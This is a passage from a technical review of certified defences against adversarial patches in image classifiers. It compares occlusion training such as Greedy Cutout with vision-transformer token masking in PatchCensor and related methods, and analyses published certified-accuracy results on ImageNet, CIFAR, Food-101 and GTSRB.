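| Random draws, both sizes | 0 | 50.3 / 58.3 | 77.1 / 88.4 | 51.6 / 68.5 | 56.7 / 67.7 |
| Saliency-guided, both sizes | 4 | 51.1 / – | 79.6 / – | 55.0 / – | 55.8 / – |
| Greedy, small masks | 71 | 57.6 / 63.8 | 84.9 / 91.8 | 61.8 / 74.3 | 69.5 / 77.9 |
| Greedy, multi-size | 26 | 56.6 / 62.3 | 84.3 / 92.0 | 61.0 / 74.5 | 67.5 / 76.8 |
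| Exhaustive, small masks | 666 | – / – | 85.1 / 89.5 | 62.5 / 70.2 | 69.3 / 78.1 |

Training on random draws from the detector's own masks does no better than training with free Cutout, which is surprising because the certificate depends on exactly those masks. Drawing from both mask sizes does about as well as Cutout, and drawing from only the small masks does worse on every dataset, by up to six points.

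The size of the squares probably explains this. Over ten epochs, free Cutout has about a 77% chance of fully hiding any given 69-pixel region of an image at least once, compared with 43% for random draws of small masks. So free Cutout trains the network more often with the relevant regions hidden, even though its squares don't line up with them. Saxena and colleagues got a large gain from random draws of small masks on traffic signs, but their baseline had no occlusion training, so their result doesn't contradict this.

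The best evidence for worst-case training comes from comparing greedy search over the small masks with random draws from the same masks. Both methods apply two small masks to each training image and differ only in how they choose them. Choosing by loss instead of at random added 8.6 points for the ResNet and 7.1 for the ViT on ImageNet, and 19.1 and 16.6 on SVHN. These gains are larger than those over free Cutout, and a poor choice of mask size can't explain them.

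Saliency-guided masking tries to find the most damaging occlusions with less computation. Grad-CAM identifies the parts of the image that contributed most to the network's prediction, and the masks are placed there. This barely beat Cutout, which needs no extra computation, on ImageNet and SVHN, and added about two points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. DeVries and Taylor's early comparison of targeted and random squares had similar results.

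Masking the most important part of an image doesn't always seem to do the most harm. Saha and colleagues suggest this is because a mask also adds long artificial edges, which can mislead the network depending on where they fall. They didn't test this explanation, but searching for the mask that gives the highest loss would pick up such effects whatever their cause, while a saliency map wouldn't.

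### Why would a more thorough search do worse?

On CIFAR-100, the ViT certified 70.2% of images when trained with exhaustive search over the small masks, compared with 74.3% for greedy search over the same masks and 74.5% for the multi-size greedy version. On CIFAR-10, exhaustive search was also more than two points worse than either greedy method. This is odd because exhaustive search always finds a pair of masks at least as bad as the greedy one, and Saha and colleagues expected it to come close to the best result that any choice of masks could achieve.

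Perhaps the worst pairs make the image unrecognisable. If two masks together hide the whole animal, that pair will often have the highest loss, so the program will keep choosing it. With the animal hidden, the network can only memorise the picture or guess from the background, which might make it worse on other images. The greedy search sometimes misses these pairs, so it would do less damage.

This sounds plausible, but the other results don't fit it well:

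- Two large masks can blank 40% of the image, against 19% for two small ones, so exhaustive search over the large masks should suffer more. It didn't. On CIFAR-100 the ViT then certified 74.6%, slightly more than the 74.2% it reached with the greedy search over the large masks.
- The ResNet showed no drop. On CIFAR-100 it certified 62.5% after exhaustive search over the small masks and 61.8% after the greedy search.
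- On SVHN, where two masks can easily hide most of a digit, the ViT did about equally well with both searches.

So unrecognisable images are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Those two training runs may have gone wrong, perhaps because the learning rate didn't suit the harder images. Saha and colleagues don't discuss the drop or report repeated runs. Someone could check by repeating the training with different random seeds and looking at which pairs the search picked.

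This hardly matters in practice, because exhaustive search improves results too little to justify the extra computation. With 36 masks at test time, it never beat the two-round search over the same training masks by more than 0.7 points.

### A one-mask version for detection

For detection, the matching objective has only one mask in it:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maximum over all masks m of ℓ( f_θ(x ⊙ m), y ) ]

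This is easier to train for than the two-mask version. The program can find the exact maximum in 36 forward passes, about half of what the greedy search needs for pairs, and the first two steps of the multi-size search could approximate it in 13. The bicycle problem disappears because there is no second mask to choose. One mask also hides less than two, so fewer of the worst cases should be hopeless. As before, an image qualifies for certified detection if its maximum loss is below 0.69.

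No published study seems to have tried this. Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest. They used the standard fine-tuning for *MRCert*, their recovery method, and say that more specific fine-tuning might improve its results, but they didn't test this.

The two-mask results are of little use for estimating how much detection would improve. With Greedy Cutout, the ViT reaches 63.1% against a 2% patch, which is a lower bound for detection with the same network. But Zhou and colleagues (2025) already measured 69.3% for plain agreement with a different network, so the bound is too low to be informative.

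I would guess that a ViT would gain little on ImageNet and a convolutional network somewhat more. Detection against a 2% patch blanks about 8% of the image at a time. Recovery against a 1% patch blanks up to 12%, so it is the harder task by area, and Greedy Cutout improved it by only 0.4 points for the ViT but 4.7 for the ResNet. But those networks trained on pairs of much larger masks, and training on the right single masks could work better. Datasets like SVHN, where even the ViT gained a lot, also leave more room for improvement.

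### CertMask's larger gains come from somewhere else

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a ViT and a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser and 64.9% for multi-size Greedy Cutout. (Saha and colleagues' own figure for Greedy Cutout is slightly lower, at 63.1%.) The paper attributes the improvement to better masks, which raises the question of whether worst-case training is still necessary.

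Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with the same random Cutout as PatchCleanser, so the gain must come from the masks or from what they count as certified.

The masks do differ. CertMask blanks one region at a time, and its masks for a 2% patch are only 48 pixels wide, so each covers less than 5% of the image. They overlap so heavily that six of them hide any patch. Smaller masks make classification easier, but CertMask needs many of them. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, this setting needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies of each image, more than the 666 that PatchCleanser needs to certify an image with pairs of masks. They describe CertMask as needing less computation because its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than the square of that number, but that doesn't help when there are this many masks.

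The guarantee is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues claim certified recovery for a system that picks a label by voting. If all copies agree on a label, the system returns it. If they disagree and some label appears exactly six times, it returns that label, assuming those are the six copies without the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

Their theorems prove that the masks cover every possible patch often enough, but they don't prove that the vote returns the right label, and it can return the wrong one. Suppose six masks hide the patch, and all six of those copies get the right label. The guarantee has to hold whatever the attacker achieves on the remaining copies. If all but one of those get the same wrong label, the right label appears seven times instead of six, and the system falls back on the majority label, which is wrong.

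If the system raised an alert whenever the copies disagreed, one-mask correctness would be enough for certified detection. If this is the condition Lyu and colleagues checked on their test images, then 75.5% is a respectable detection result, but it isn't comparable to the recovery figures from PatchCleanser and Greedy Cutout. Xiang and colleagues had already certified 74.3% in 2021 with one-mask agreement and a ViT, so most of CertMask's 13-point lead over PatchCleanser could come from the easier guarantee.

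## The case for choosing an architecture that can ignore missing regions

Cutout and Greedy Cutout train a classifier to tolerate blanked squares. Huang and colleagues argue that a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) needs no occlusion training, because it can leave part of an image out of its computation instead of processing a blank square. They released their certified detector, PatchCensor, in 2021 and published it in 2023. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, it certified 67.2% of images with an off-the-shelf ViT and 69.4% after fine-tuning.

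### What a blank square does to a convolutional network

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the detector has to fill the masked region, usually with black or grey. The network then processes the fill like any other part of the image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) uses the term "missingness bias" for the errors caused by the fill itself rather than by the loss of what it covers.

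Some of these errors start at the border of the square, because many filters in the first layers detect edges. The vertical-edge filter from the example of sparsity-invariant convolution should give 0 on an area of uniform brightness 0.6. If a black square covers the right column of pixels, an ordinary convolution with this filter gives 1.8, the same as for a real edge between grey and black. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found unusually strong activations along the edge of a masked square in ResNet-50, and they suspect that edge filters cause them.

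Convolutions and normalisation layers add constants, so a region blanked out with zeros soon contains other values. Each 3 × 3 convolution also mixes values across the region's border, reaching one position further each time. ResNet-50 ends by averaging a 7 × 7 grid of features, and a 64 × 64-pixel mask covers the area of about four of those 49 positions, so roughly 8% of the average comes from the masked area.

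The network can also treat the mask as part of the scene. When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image in scattered 16-pixel squares, ResNet-50 labelled a large share of them as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that it often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the mask was black.

They reduced these problems with a technique called layer masking, which needs no retraining. Before each convolution, it fills a thin margin just inside the masked region with the average of the neighbouring visible values. It passes the mask from layer to layer along with the image, and at the end it averages only the visible positions. In the edge example, the margin gets a brightness of 0.6 and the filter gives 0, as it should. (The sparsity-invariant convolution gave 0.3.)

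With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet when half of each image's 16-pixel squares were removed at random. Across all amounts of removal, from none to the whole image, its accuracy averaged 58%, compared with 24% when the removed squares were filled with grey and 18% when they were filled with black. The output depends only on visible pixels, so the proof behind certified detection would still hold. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that patch defences might benefit, but they didn't test one.

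### How a vision transformer leaves tokens out

A ViT represents each token as a vector and adds a code for its position. With 16-pixel squares, a 224 × 224 image gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens. The network adds one more, the class token, which has no pixels, and predicts the label from that token's final vector.

Tokens exchange information only in the attention layers. In each of these, token i receives a weighted average of the contents of all the tokens:

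zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + Mⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d + Mₗ)

The network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from each token. The product qᵢ·kⱼ determines how strongly token i draws on token j. The dimension of the query and key vectors is d. The attention mask M is 0 for visible tokens and −∞ for hidden ones. Since exp(−∞) = 0, hidden tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

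Suppose a token attends to three others with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the detector hides the third. The first two weights become 0.625 and 0.375, which still add up to one, and the network doesn't have to process a black square or its artificial edges.

PatchCensor applies the same mask in every attention layer. The hidden tokens remain in memory and still attend to the visible ones, but no token attends to them, so their contents never reach the class token.

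The alternative, called token dropping, is to delete the hidden tokens after adding the position codes and before the first attention layer. It gives the same label as attention masking, because the other layers process each token separately, and it saves the computation on the deleted tokens. The remaining tokens keep their original position codes, so deleting the others doesn't shift the rest of the picture.

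Both methods work for certification only if each token starts with information from only its own square. If an earlier layer mixed neighbouring squares, information from the adversarial patch could reach visible tokens before the mask took effect. The detector must also remove every token whose square the patch touches, even if the patch covers only one row of pixels in that square.

PatchCleanser blanks pixels instead of using either method, even when its base classifier is a ViT. Most of its default masks start partway through a token, so the ViT receives some tokens that are entirely blank and others that are partly blank.

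### Counting PatchCensor's masks

Huang and colleagues calculate the width of the mask, in tokens, from the width of the patch:

N = ⌈patch width / token width⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. A 32-pixel patch covers two 16-pixel tokens per axis if it lines up with the grid but touches three if it shifts by one pixel. The mask must therefore be N = 3 tokens wide, or 48 pixels. It moves one token at a time and has 14 − 3 + 1 = 12 positions along each axis, which makes 12 × 12 = 144 masks.

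Each PatchCensor mask hides nine of the 196 tokens, or 4.6% of the image. PatchCleanser by default uses 36 masks against the same patch, each hiding about 8% of the image. PatchCensor hides less of each copy, but four times as many copies have to agree.

Larger tokens change this balance. With 32-pixel tokens, the image is a 7 × 7 grid, N is 2, and the detector needs 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, the same number and size as PatchCleanser's. Huang and colleagues tested both token sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images without fine-tuning. Certified accuracy was similar, and the larger tokens took much less time. They also compared three sizes of ViT and were surprised that the smallest, with 22 million parameters, was the fastest and the best at certification. They suggest that the larger models overfitted.

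The formula overcounts by one token at a few patch widths. For example, a 33-pixel patch can touch at most three tokens per axis, but the formula gives four. Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP* (2022), use the exact formula, ⌈(p − 1)/16⌉ + 1 for a patch p pixels wide. Both formulas give the same result for the 32-pixel patch. With either one, a set of masks built for one patch size also covers all smaller patches.

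### Token dropping saves little time in detection

The best measurements of speed come from *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which addresses certified recovery with a different method from double masking. Its system, based on derandomized smoothing, hides everything except a narrow column of the image, classifies the column, and repeats this for all 224 column positions. The system predicts the label with the most votes and certifies the prediction only if its lead over the runner-up is large enough.

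A column 19 pixels wide touches at most three of the 14 columns of tokens, so the ViT can drop at least 154 of its 196 tokens. A small ViT took 14.0 seconds to process 1,024 images this way, while a ResNet-50 of similar size took 149.5 seconds because it also has to process the masked pixels. Dropping the tokens barely changed the ViT's accuracy. Salman and colleagues also moved the column ten pixels at a time instead of one, which reduced the time for a larger ViT from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds.

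Dropping tokens saves much less computation in detection, because each mask hides so little of the image. Removing nine of 196 tokens cuts computation by about 5% in the layers that process tokens separately. It cuts the computation for comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers by about 9%, because that grows with the square of the number of tokens. Classifying 144 masked copies therefore still takes as much computation as more than 130 ordinary runs of the network, so speeding up detection further requires fewer masks.

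### How well do the two architectures cope with occlusion?

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment most often cited as evidence that ViTs tolerate missing regions. The researchers divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 196 squares and blacked out some of them. Their procedure, despite being called PatchDrop, sets pixels to zero and keeps every token. With half of the squares blacked out at random, ResNet-50 labelled 0.1% of the images correctly, while DeiT-S, a ViT with about as many parameters, labelled 70% correctly. A larger version, DeiT-B, labelled 37% correctly with nine tenths of each image blacked out.

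In another test, they shrank each image to 128 × 128 pixels and put it in one corner of a black frame of the usual size. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 5.4% correctly. The whole scene is still visible in each image. It is smaller and less detailed, but the black surroundings probably explain much of ResNet-50's failure.

These gaps exaggerate the difference that matters to a patch detector. A detector blanks one solid square, whereas PatchDrop scatters small ones, and the scattered pattern is especially harmful to a CNN's accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed squares from ResNet-50's input, either at random or starting with the most important parts of the image. With black filling, average accuracy was 18% when the order was random and 34% when the most important parts were removed first. Those parts tend to lie next to each other, so removing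 them leaves a less maze-like pattern, which does less harm even though the image loses more important content. Naseer and colleagues also found that the gap between the architectures shrank considerably with much larger squares, which they think is because large squares can hide everything that identifies the object.

The networks were also trained differently. DeiT is trained with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and is more robust to masking than a plain ViT. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 whose augmentation included grey areas lost far less accuracy under grey masks than a standard ResNet-50.

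Jain and colleagues addressed the second problem by training a ResNet-50 and a small ViT with the same two augmentations, random cropping and horizontal flipping. They removed 16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet images, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the tokens for the ViT, and checked whether the predicted label changed. The ResNet's label changed quickly, even when they removed the least important squares first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most of the ResNet's new labels were unrelated to the original ones. The ViT kept its label on many more images, and when it changed, the new label was usually related to the original.

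ResNet-50 had the same trouble in repeat tests with other filling colours, irregular regions, and squares from 14 to 56 pixels wide. It had less trouble with the largest squares, which are close in size to a detector's masks.

This comparison changes both the architecture and the way of removing squares, so Jain and colleagues also tested the ViT with blacked-out squares. It did much better than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens improved it further. So part of the ViT's advantage doesn't come from dropping tokens, and PatchCleanser benefits from that part too. Naseer and colleagues found that ViTs did better when the size of the black squares was a multiple of the token size. Unlike most of PatchCleanser's masks, PatchCensor's always fit the token grid.

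The most direct support for Huang and colleagues' claim comes from an experiment in which both networks were retrained with half of the squares removed from every training image. The ResNet became much more stable under occlusion, but the ViT barely changed. Jain and colleagues, who ran the experiment, conclude that retraining is important for CNNs and unnecessary for ViTs that drop tokens.

This is convincing for their purpose of explaining a network's predictions, but certification is stricter. Their test removes squares in a particular order and reports how many predictions stay the same on average, whereas PatchCensor requires the right label under all 144 masks. Retraining could make a ViT fail less often under its worst mask without changing its average result.

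Occlusion training doesn't always close the gap between the architectures either. Salman and colleagues trained both kinds of network on narrow columns of ImageNet images, and the small ViT was still up to 12 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on such columns, though these hide far more of the image than a detector's masks do. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeated the argument for discarding tokens, with examples of masked images that ViTs label correctly and ResNet-50 does not.

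### Pretraining on hidden tokens

A ViT can also learn to handle missing tokens before it learns any labels. A masked autoencoder (MAE) does this in three steps:

1. The training program hides a random selection of tokens, three quarters of them in the standard recipe.
2. The ViT processes only the visible tokens.
3. A small second network takes the result, with placeholders for the hidden tokens, and tries to reconstruct the missing pixels. The error in the reconstruction trains both networks.

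Developers then discard the second network and fine-tune the ViT on labelled images. Only the fine-tuning needs labels, so the earlier training can use any collection of images. A ViT trained on a quarter of each image's tokens should lose little accuracy when a detector removes a twentieth of them.

In ViP, Li, Zhang and Xie tested an MAE-pretrained ViT for certified detection without training it on masks for that purpose. They report an improvement of up to about 16% over PatchCensor on ImageNet.

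This result is weaker evidence for the architecture than it seems. PatchCensor also uses a ViT that excludes tokens, so the architecture can't explain ViP's advantage over it. The pretraining is an obvious candidate explanation, and it is a form of occlusion training without labels. The two ViTs may also differ in accuracy on whole images, which would affect certified accuracy.

ViP can also use fewer masks by hiding a full-height vertical band instead of a square. Against a 32-pixel patch, the band has to be three tokens wide and has only 12 positions, compared with 144 for the square. Each band hides 42 tokens, so token dropping also saves more computation per copy, and all 12 copies together take less computation than ten ordinary runs. However, the classifier has to classify the image with 21% of it hidden instead of 4.6%.

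Li and colleagues were the first to extend certified detection to an attacker with two patches. If the patches are far apart, a mask large enough to cover both might have to hide almost the whole image. Their method avoids this by letting the mask wrap around, so that a mask that runs off the right edge continues on the left, and one that runs off the bottom continues at the top.

Along one axis, the 14 token positions then form a ring, so the starts of the two patches are at most seven positions apart, going the shorter way around. Each patch touches at most three tokens per axis, so a mask 7 + 3 = 10 tokens wide always covers both. The mask can start at any of the 196 tokens, and it hides 100 of them. The guarantee therefore requires the classifier to give the right label at every mask position, with just over half of the image hidden. Few classifiers could do this without a good way of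 ignoring hidden regions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, also used reconstruction, but for certified recovery with narrow columns. They trained the ViT to predict labels and reconstruct hidden tokens at the same time, and made the task harder in stages. The network first receives 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it. It then receives a band covering 30% and reconstructs the 60% around it, and finally receives only the narrow column and reconstructs the surrounding 30%.

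On CIFAR-10 with a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, Chen and colleagues' full method raised certified recovery for a small ViT from 51.8% to 65.1%. But Salman and colleagues had reached 63.8% with a ViT of the same size and no reconstruction, so most of that gain may reflect a weak baseline. The gain for a larger ViT, from 70.8% to 76.4%, is more convincing because the baseline was already above the 67.6% that Salman and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues also changed the attention layers to process each column separately, and these figures don't separate the effect of that change from the effect of reconstruction. Masking-based recovery has since overtaken voting methods of this kind, according to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

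### Are vision transformers easier to fool with a patch?

A classifier that tolerates missing regions can still be vulnerable to adversarial ones. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues that found ViTs significantly more vulnerable to adversarial patches than CNNs. They also cite Patch-Fool, an attack by Fu and colleagues that targets the attention mechanism and does more damage to ViTs. Attention could well help an attacker, because it lets one token influence every other token within a single layer, whereas a convolution spreads information gradually.

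Other researchers disagree. Naseer and colleagues found ViTs more robust than CNNs to a universal patch, a single design that the attacker uses on every image. Salman and colleagues found that simple patch attacks easily break both kinds of network. The type of attack may explain some of the disagreement, since a patch designed to target attention should harm a ViT more than a general-purpose patch would.

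Certified detection doesn't depend on how vulnerable the network is to patches. The proof relies only on the masked copy of the image in which the mask hides the whole patch. An attacker may design a patch whose keys attract nearly all the network's attention, but in that copy the attention mask adds −∞ to the patch's scores, so its attention weights are zero however high those scores were. The ViT therefore gives the same label as it would for the clean image with the same tokens hidden. Certified accuracy is also measured on clean images, so vulnerability to patches doesn't affect it.

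The vulnerability does matter for images without a certificate, because an attacker can more often make all the copies of such an image agree on a wrong label when the network is easier to fool.

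## How much of the tolerance comes from architecture and how much from training

Huang and colleagues argue that a pretrained ViT already tolerates missing regions well enough for certified detection. Saha and colleagues argue that training on the right occlusions improves every network, including ViTs. Both can be right, so the disagreement is about the size of each effect. The best evidence is an experiment in which Huang and colleagues varied the architecture and the masked fine-tuning separately. With a 2% patch, the two mattered about equally on CIFAR-10, but architecture mattered far more on ImageNet. However, the two networks differed in more than architecture, and neither seems to have had the best training available.

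### The PatchCensor comparison

Huang and colleagues compared ViT-B/16, which has 16-pixel tokens and 87 million parameters, with ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters. Both were pretrained on ImageNet. The ViT ran inside PatchCensor, which hides tokens in the attention layers. The ResNet ran inside an adapted version of the Minority Reports detector, which uses the same mask positions but blanks pixels, because a CNN has no tokens to hide.

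The patches covered between 0.5% and 25% of the image. On a 224 × 224 image, these are squares 16 to 112 pixels wide, or one to seven tokens. Each mask is one token wider than the patch, so the smallest patch needs 169 masks that each hide 2% of the image, and the largest needs 49 that each hide about a third.

Huang and colleagues tested each network with and without masked fine-tuning, in which they trained it further on images with randomly placed regions missing. They matched the size of these regions to the patch size, so each patch size had its own fine-tuned network. The other networks had also learned each dataset's classes, but from whole images.

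The table shows certified accuracy for detection (one mask), in per cent. The first number in each cell is without masked fine-tuning and the second is with it. Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| Patch | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-10, ResNet | Food-101, ViT | Food-101, ResNet | ImageNet, ViT | ImageNet, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.6 → 95.7 | 79.5 → 90.6 | 77.1 → 72.6 | 66.3 → 70.6 | 72.0 → 73.7 | 62.7 → 61.8 |
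| 2.0% | 90.1 → 92.8 | 68.5 → 86.8 | 72.3 → 67.6 | 60.4 → 64.8 | 67.2 → 69.4 | 56.0 → 56.3 |
| 4.6% | 84.1 → 88.3 | 54.9 → 83.3 | 66.6 → 63.4 | 53.4 → 59.2 | 61.9 → 65.0 | 49.5 → 51.2 |
| 8.2% | 76.2 → 82.9 | 41.4 → 79.8 | 60.0 → 58.7 | 45.9 → 53.2 | 56.4 → 60.5 | 42.9 → 48.2 |
| 12.8% | 67.4 → 75.5 | 31.3 → 74.9 | 52.8 → 53.5 | 38.7 → 48.6 | 50.5 → 55.4 | 36.2 → 43.4 |
| 18.4% | 58.9 → 66.7 | 23.8 → 71.0 | 44.9 → 47.2 | 31.7 → 44.3 | 44.1 → 50.7 | 30.1 → 38.8 |
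| 25.0% | 48.5 → 55.9 | 18.5 → 65.6 | 36.6 → 42.3 | 24.7 → 38.6 | 37.1 → 45.6 | 24.1 → 34.8 |

On the fourth dataset, GTSRB (German traffic signs), both networks depended heavily on fine-tuning. With a 2% patch, fine-tuning raised the ViT from 40.9% to 70.3% and the ResNet from 22.0% to 48.4%.

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which differ in places from its text and summary. The text gives the ResNet's average gain from fine-tuning on Food-101 as 19.02 points, but the detailed results average 8.3 points. Someone probably copied the 19.02 from GTSRB, where it is the ResNet's average gain. The summary for CIFAR-10 shows the two networks nearly level, at 84.1% for the ViT and 83.3% for the ResNet, but those numbers match a ViT without masked fine-tuning and a ResNet with it. For the same masks, the ViT led by 84.1% to 54.9% when neither network had masked fine-tuning and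 by 88.3% to 83.3% when both did.

Without masked fine-tuning, the ViT certified more images than the ResNet in every row of the table. It also beat the fine-tuned ResNet in 16 of the 21 comparisons. Four of the five exceptions were on CIFAR-10, with patches of 8.2% and above, and the fifth was on Food-101 with the largest patch. These results are good support for Huang and colleagues' advice that developers can use a pretrained ViT without masked fine-tuning, at least for small patches on ordinary photographs.

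### Dividing the gap between the two effects

With a 2% patch and no masked fine-tuning, the ViT led by 22 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on Food-101 and 11 on ImageNet. When both networks had masked fine-tuning, its lead fell to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Food-101 but rose to 13 on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10 this happened because the ResNet gained 18 points and the ViT, which had less room to improve, gained 3. On Food-101 it happened partly because the ViT lost 5 points, while the ResNet gained 4. On ImageNet the ResNet gained only 0.3 points and the ViT gained 2.2.

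Switching from the ResNet to the ViT and adding masked fine-tuning largely substitute for each other, so the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. Making both changes adds 24.3 points on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture first adds 21.6 points, and fine-tuning then adds 2.7. Fine-tuning first adds 18.3 points, and changing the architecture then adds 6.1 (the total is off by 0.1 because of rounding).

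A fair way to divide the total is to average over the two orders. Write R₀ and R₁ for the certified accuracy of the ResNet without and with masked fine-tuning, and V₀ and V₁ for the ViT. Then

architecture = ½ [(V₀ − R₀) + (V₁ − R₁)]

training = ½ [(R₁ − R₀) + (V₁ − V₀)]

and the two add up to V₁ − R₀, the whole difference. Applied to the figures above, this gives the following split in percentage points:

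| Dataset | 2% patch, architecture | 2% patch, training | 25% patch, architecture | 25% patch, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 27.2 |
| Food-101 | 7.4 | −0.1 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet | 12.1 | 1.3 | 11.9 | 9.6 |

The architecture's share is about the same for small and large patches on Food-101 and ImageNet, while training's share is much greater for large patches on all three datasets. This makes sense if ordinary pretraining prepares a network for small gaps but not for the loss of a third of the image.

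"Training" here means only the extra fine-tuning. Everything done to the two networks earlier, including any augmentation during pretraining, counts as "architecture". The split can therefore help a developer choose a ready-made network and decide whether to fine-tune it, but it doesn't show that attention tolerates missing regions better than convolution does.

### The ResNet overtakes the ViT on CIFAR-10

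On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned ViT's lead over the ResNet shrinks as the patch grows. The two are almost level at a patch size of 12.8%, and the ResNet leads by 71.0% to 66.7% at 18.4% and by 65.6% to 55.9% at 25%. Huang and colleagues infer that a CNN fine-tuned for missing regions can be more robust than a ViT on a simple dataset.

Saha and colleagues' results make this doubtful. They certified recovery, which uses two masks at once, on CIFAR-10 with a grid of nine masks. Each mask is about 98 pixels wide, so a pair can hide up to 38% of the image. Their ViT certified 83.5% of the images after random Cutout and 87.5% after Greedy Cutout, while their ResNet certified 73.0% and 79.2%. In the PatchCensor experiment, a single mask hid 33% of the image, and the fine-tuned ViT certified only 55.9%.

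Differences in the shape of the occluded regions don't easily explain a gap of almost 30 points, or why the ViT stayed well ahead of the ResNet in one experiment and fell behind it in the other. A 128-pixel mask over the centre can hide an animal that two smaller masks would leave partly visible. But two neighbouring masks in Saha and colleagues' grid merge into a block of about 162 × 98 pixels, which has nearly the same area, and their ViT had to classify images with those blocks too.

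It seems more likely that Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning didn't suit the ViT. With the largest patch, it added 7 points to the ViT and 47 to the ResNet. The ViT also falls short with smaller patches. PatchCensor needs the same masks for a patch covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image as for one covering 4.6%, so its fine-tuned ViT certified 88.3% for detection at both sizes. Saha and colleagues' ViT certified 92.0% against the 2.4% patch for recovery, which is a harder guarantee than detection.

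Huang and colleagues say that their settings might not be optimal for the ViT. They used the same configuration for both networks to compare them fairly, but the two kinds of network often need different settings. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their ResNet with a learning rate of 0.01 and their ViT with 0.001.

### The ResNet's lost accuracy on ImageNet

The ResNet may have had the opposite problem on ImageNet. Masked fine-tuning for the 2% patch reduced its clean accuracy from 80.6% to 75.5% (based on the label predicted for the whole image, regardless of alerts), whereas the ViT's rose from 81.8% to 82.7%. An image that the network no longer classifies correctly can't count as certified, so fine-tuning had to offset the ResNet's five-point loss before it could show any gain.

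Fine-tuning raised the share of the ResNet's correctly classified images that passed under every mask from 69.5% to 74.6%. If the ResNet had kept its original clean accuracy at that higher pass rate, it would have certified about 60% of all images instead of 56.3%. That estimate is probably too high, because the images the network stopped classifying correctly were likely borderline cases that would have failed under some mask anyway. Losing them raises the pass rate without making the network more tolerant.

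Other experiments suggest that the loss was avoidable. A similar ResNet that Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet with Cutout gained 11.4 points of certified recovery and lost no clean accuracy. Saha and colleagues' ResNet reached 58.9% certified recovery against a 2% patch after training with Greedy Cutout. That figure is a lower bound on its certified detection, and it already exceeds the 56.3% in the PatchCensor experiment.

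One possible cause is how the original network reached 80.6%. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 gets about 76% on ImageNet, and getting above 80% takes a longer training schedule and heavier augmentation. Simpler fine-tuning may have undone part of that gain, which would explain why the accuracy ended up so close to 76%.

So the gain of 0.3 points understates what training can do for a ResNet on ImageNet. The ViT also had room to improve, so this doesn't show that its 13-point lead is too large. Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3% of images for detection with a ViT and Cutout, five points more than PatchCensor's fine-tuned ViT.

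### Could size, pretraining or the masking method explain the ViT's lead?

Model size is the easiest explanation to rule out. ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but larger ViTs are not more tolerant. The smallest of the three ViTs that Huang and colleagues compared certified the most, and it has fewer parameters than the ResNet. Its clean accuracy of 80.5% is almost the same as the ResNet's before masked fine-tuning.

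The method of hiding regions probably isn't the main explanation either, because a ViT can beat a ResNet without attention masking. PatchCleanser blanks pixels for every network, and the ViT still led the ResNet on ImageNet by 18 points of certified recovery without Cutout and by 9 points with it. The 74.3% for detection also came from a ViT with blanked pixels. That ViT had higher clean accuracy than PatchCensor's, so the result doesn't prove that blanking pixels works as well as attention masking.

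Attention may not be essential either. ResMLP has no attention layers and can't leave blocks out. Yet in PatchCleanser without Cutout, it closed about two thirds of the gap between the ResNet and the ViT on ImageNet, despite having the lowest clean accuracy of the three. Perhaps much of the advantage comes from cutting the image into blocks, which prevents small filters from sliding across the edge of a mask. ResMLP's pretraining could also explain its advantage over the ResNet.

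Pretraining is the hardest difference to rule out. Two downloaded networks can differ in their training images, augmentations and schedules as well as their architectures. Even if both used ImageNet, one may have been trained on far more cropped, erased or mixed images than the other. Pasting one picture over part of another is a kind of occlusion training, so a network "without masked fine-tuning" may still have learned from many occluded images.

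Jain and colleagues provide the best control for differences in training by comparing a ResNet-50 and a small ViT trained the same way. The ViT was still much more stable, so architecture seems to have an effect of its own, but the size of that effect on certified accuracy is still unknown.

### ConvNeXt narrows the gap

Saha and colleagues' tests of ConvNeXt suggest that a better convolutional network helps and that convolution itself is therefore not the problem. They used ConvNeXt's "tiny" version, which is about the size of ResNet-50 and a third the size of their ViT, and blanked pixels for all the networks.

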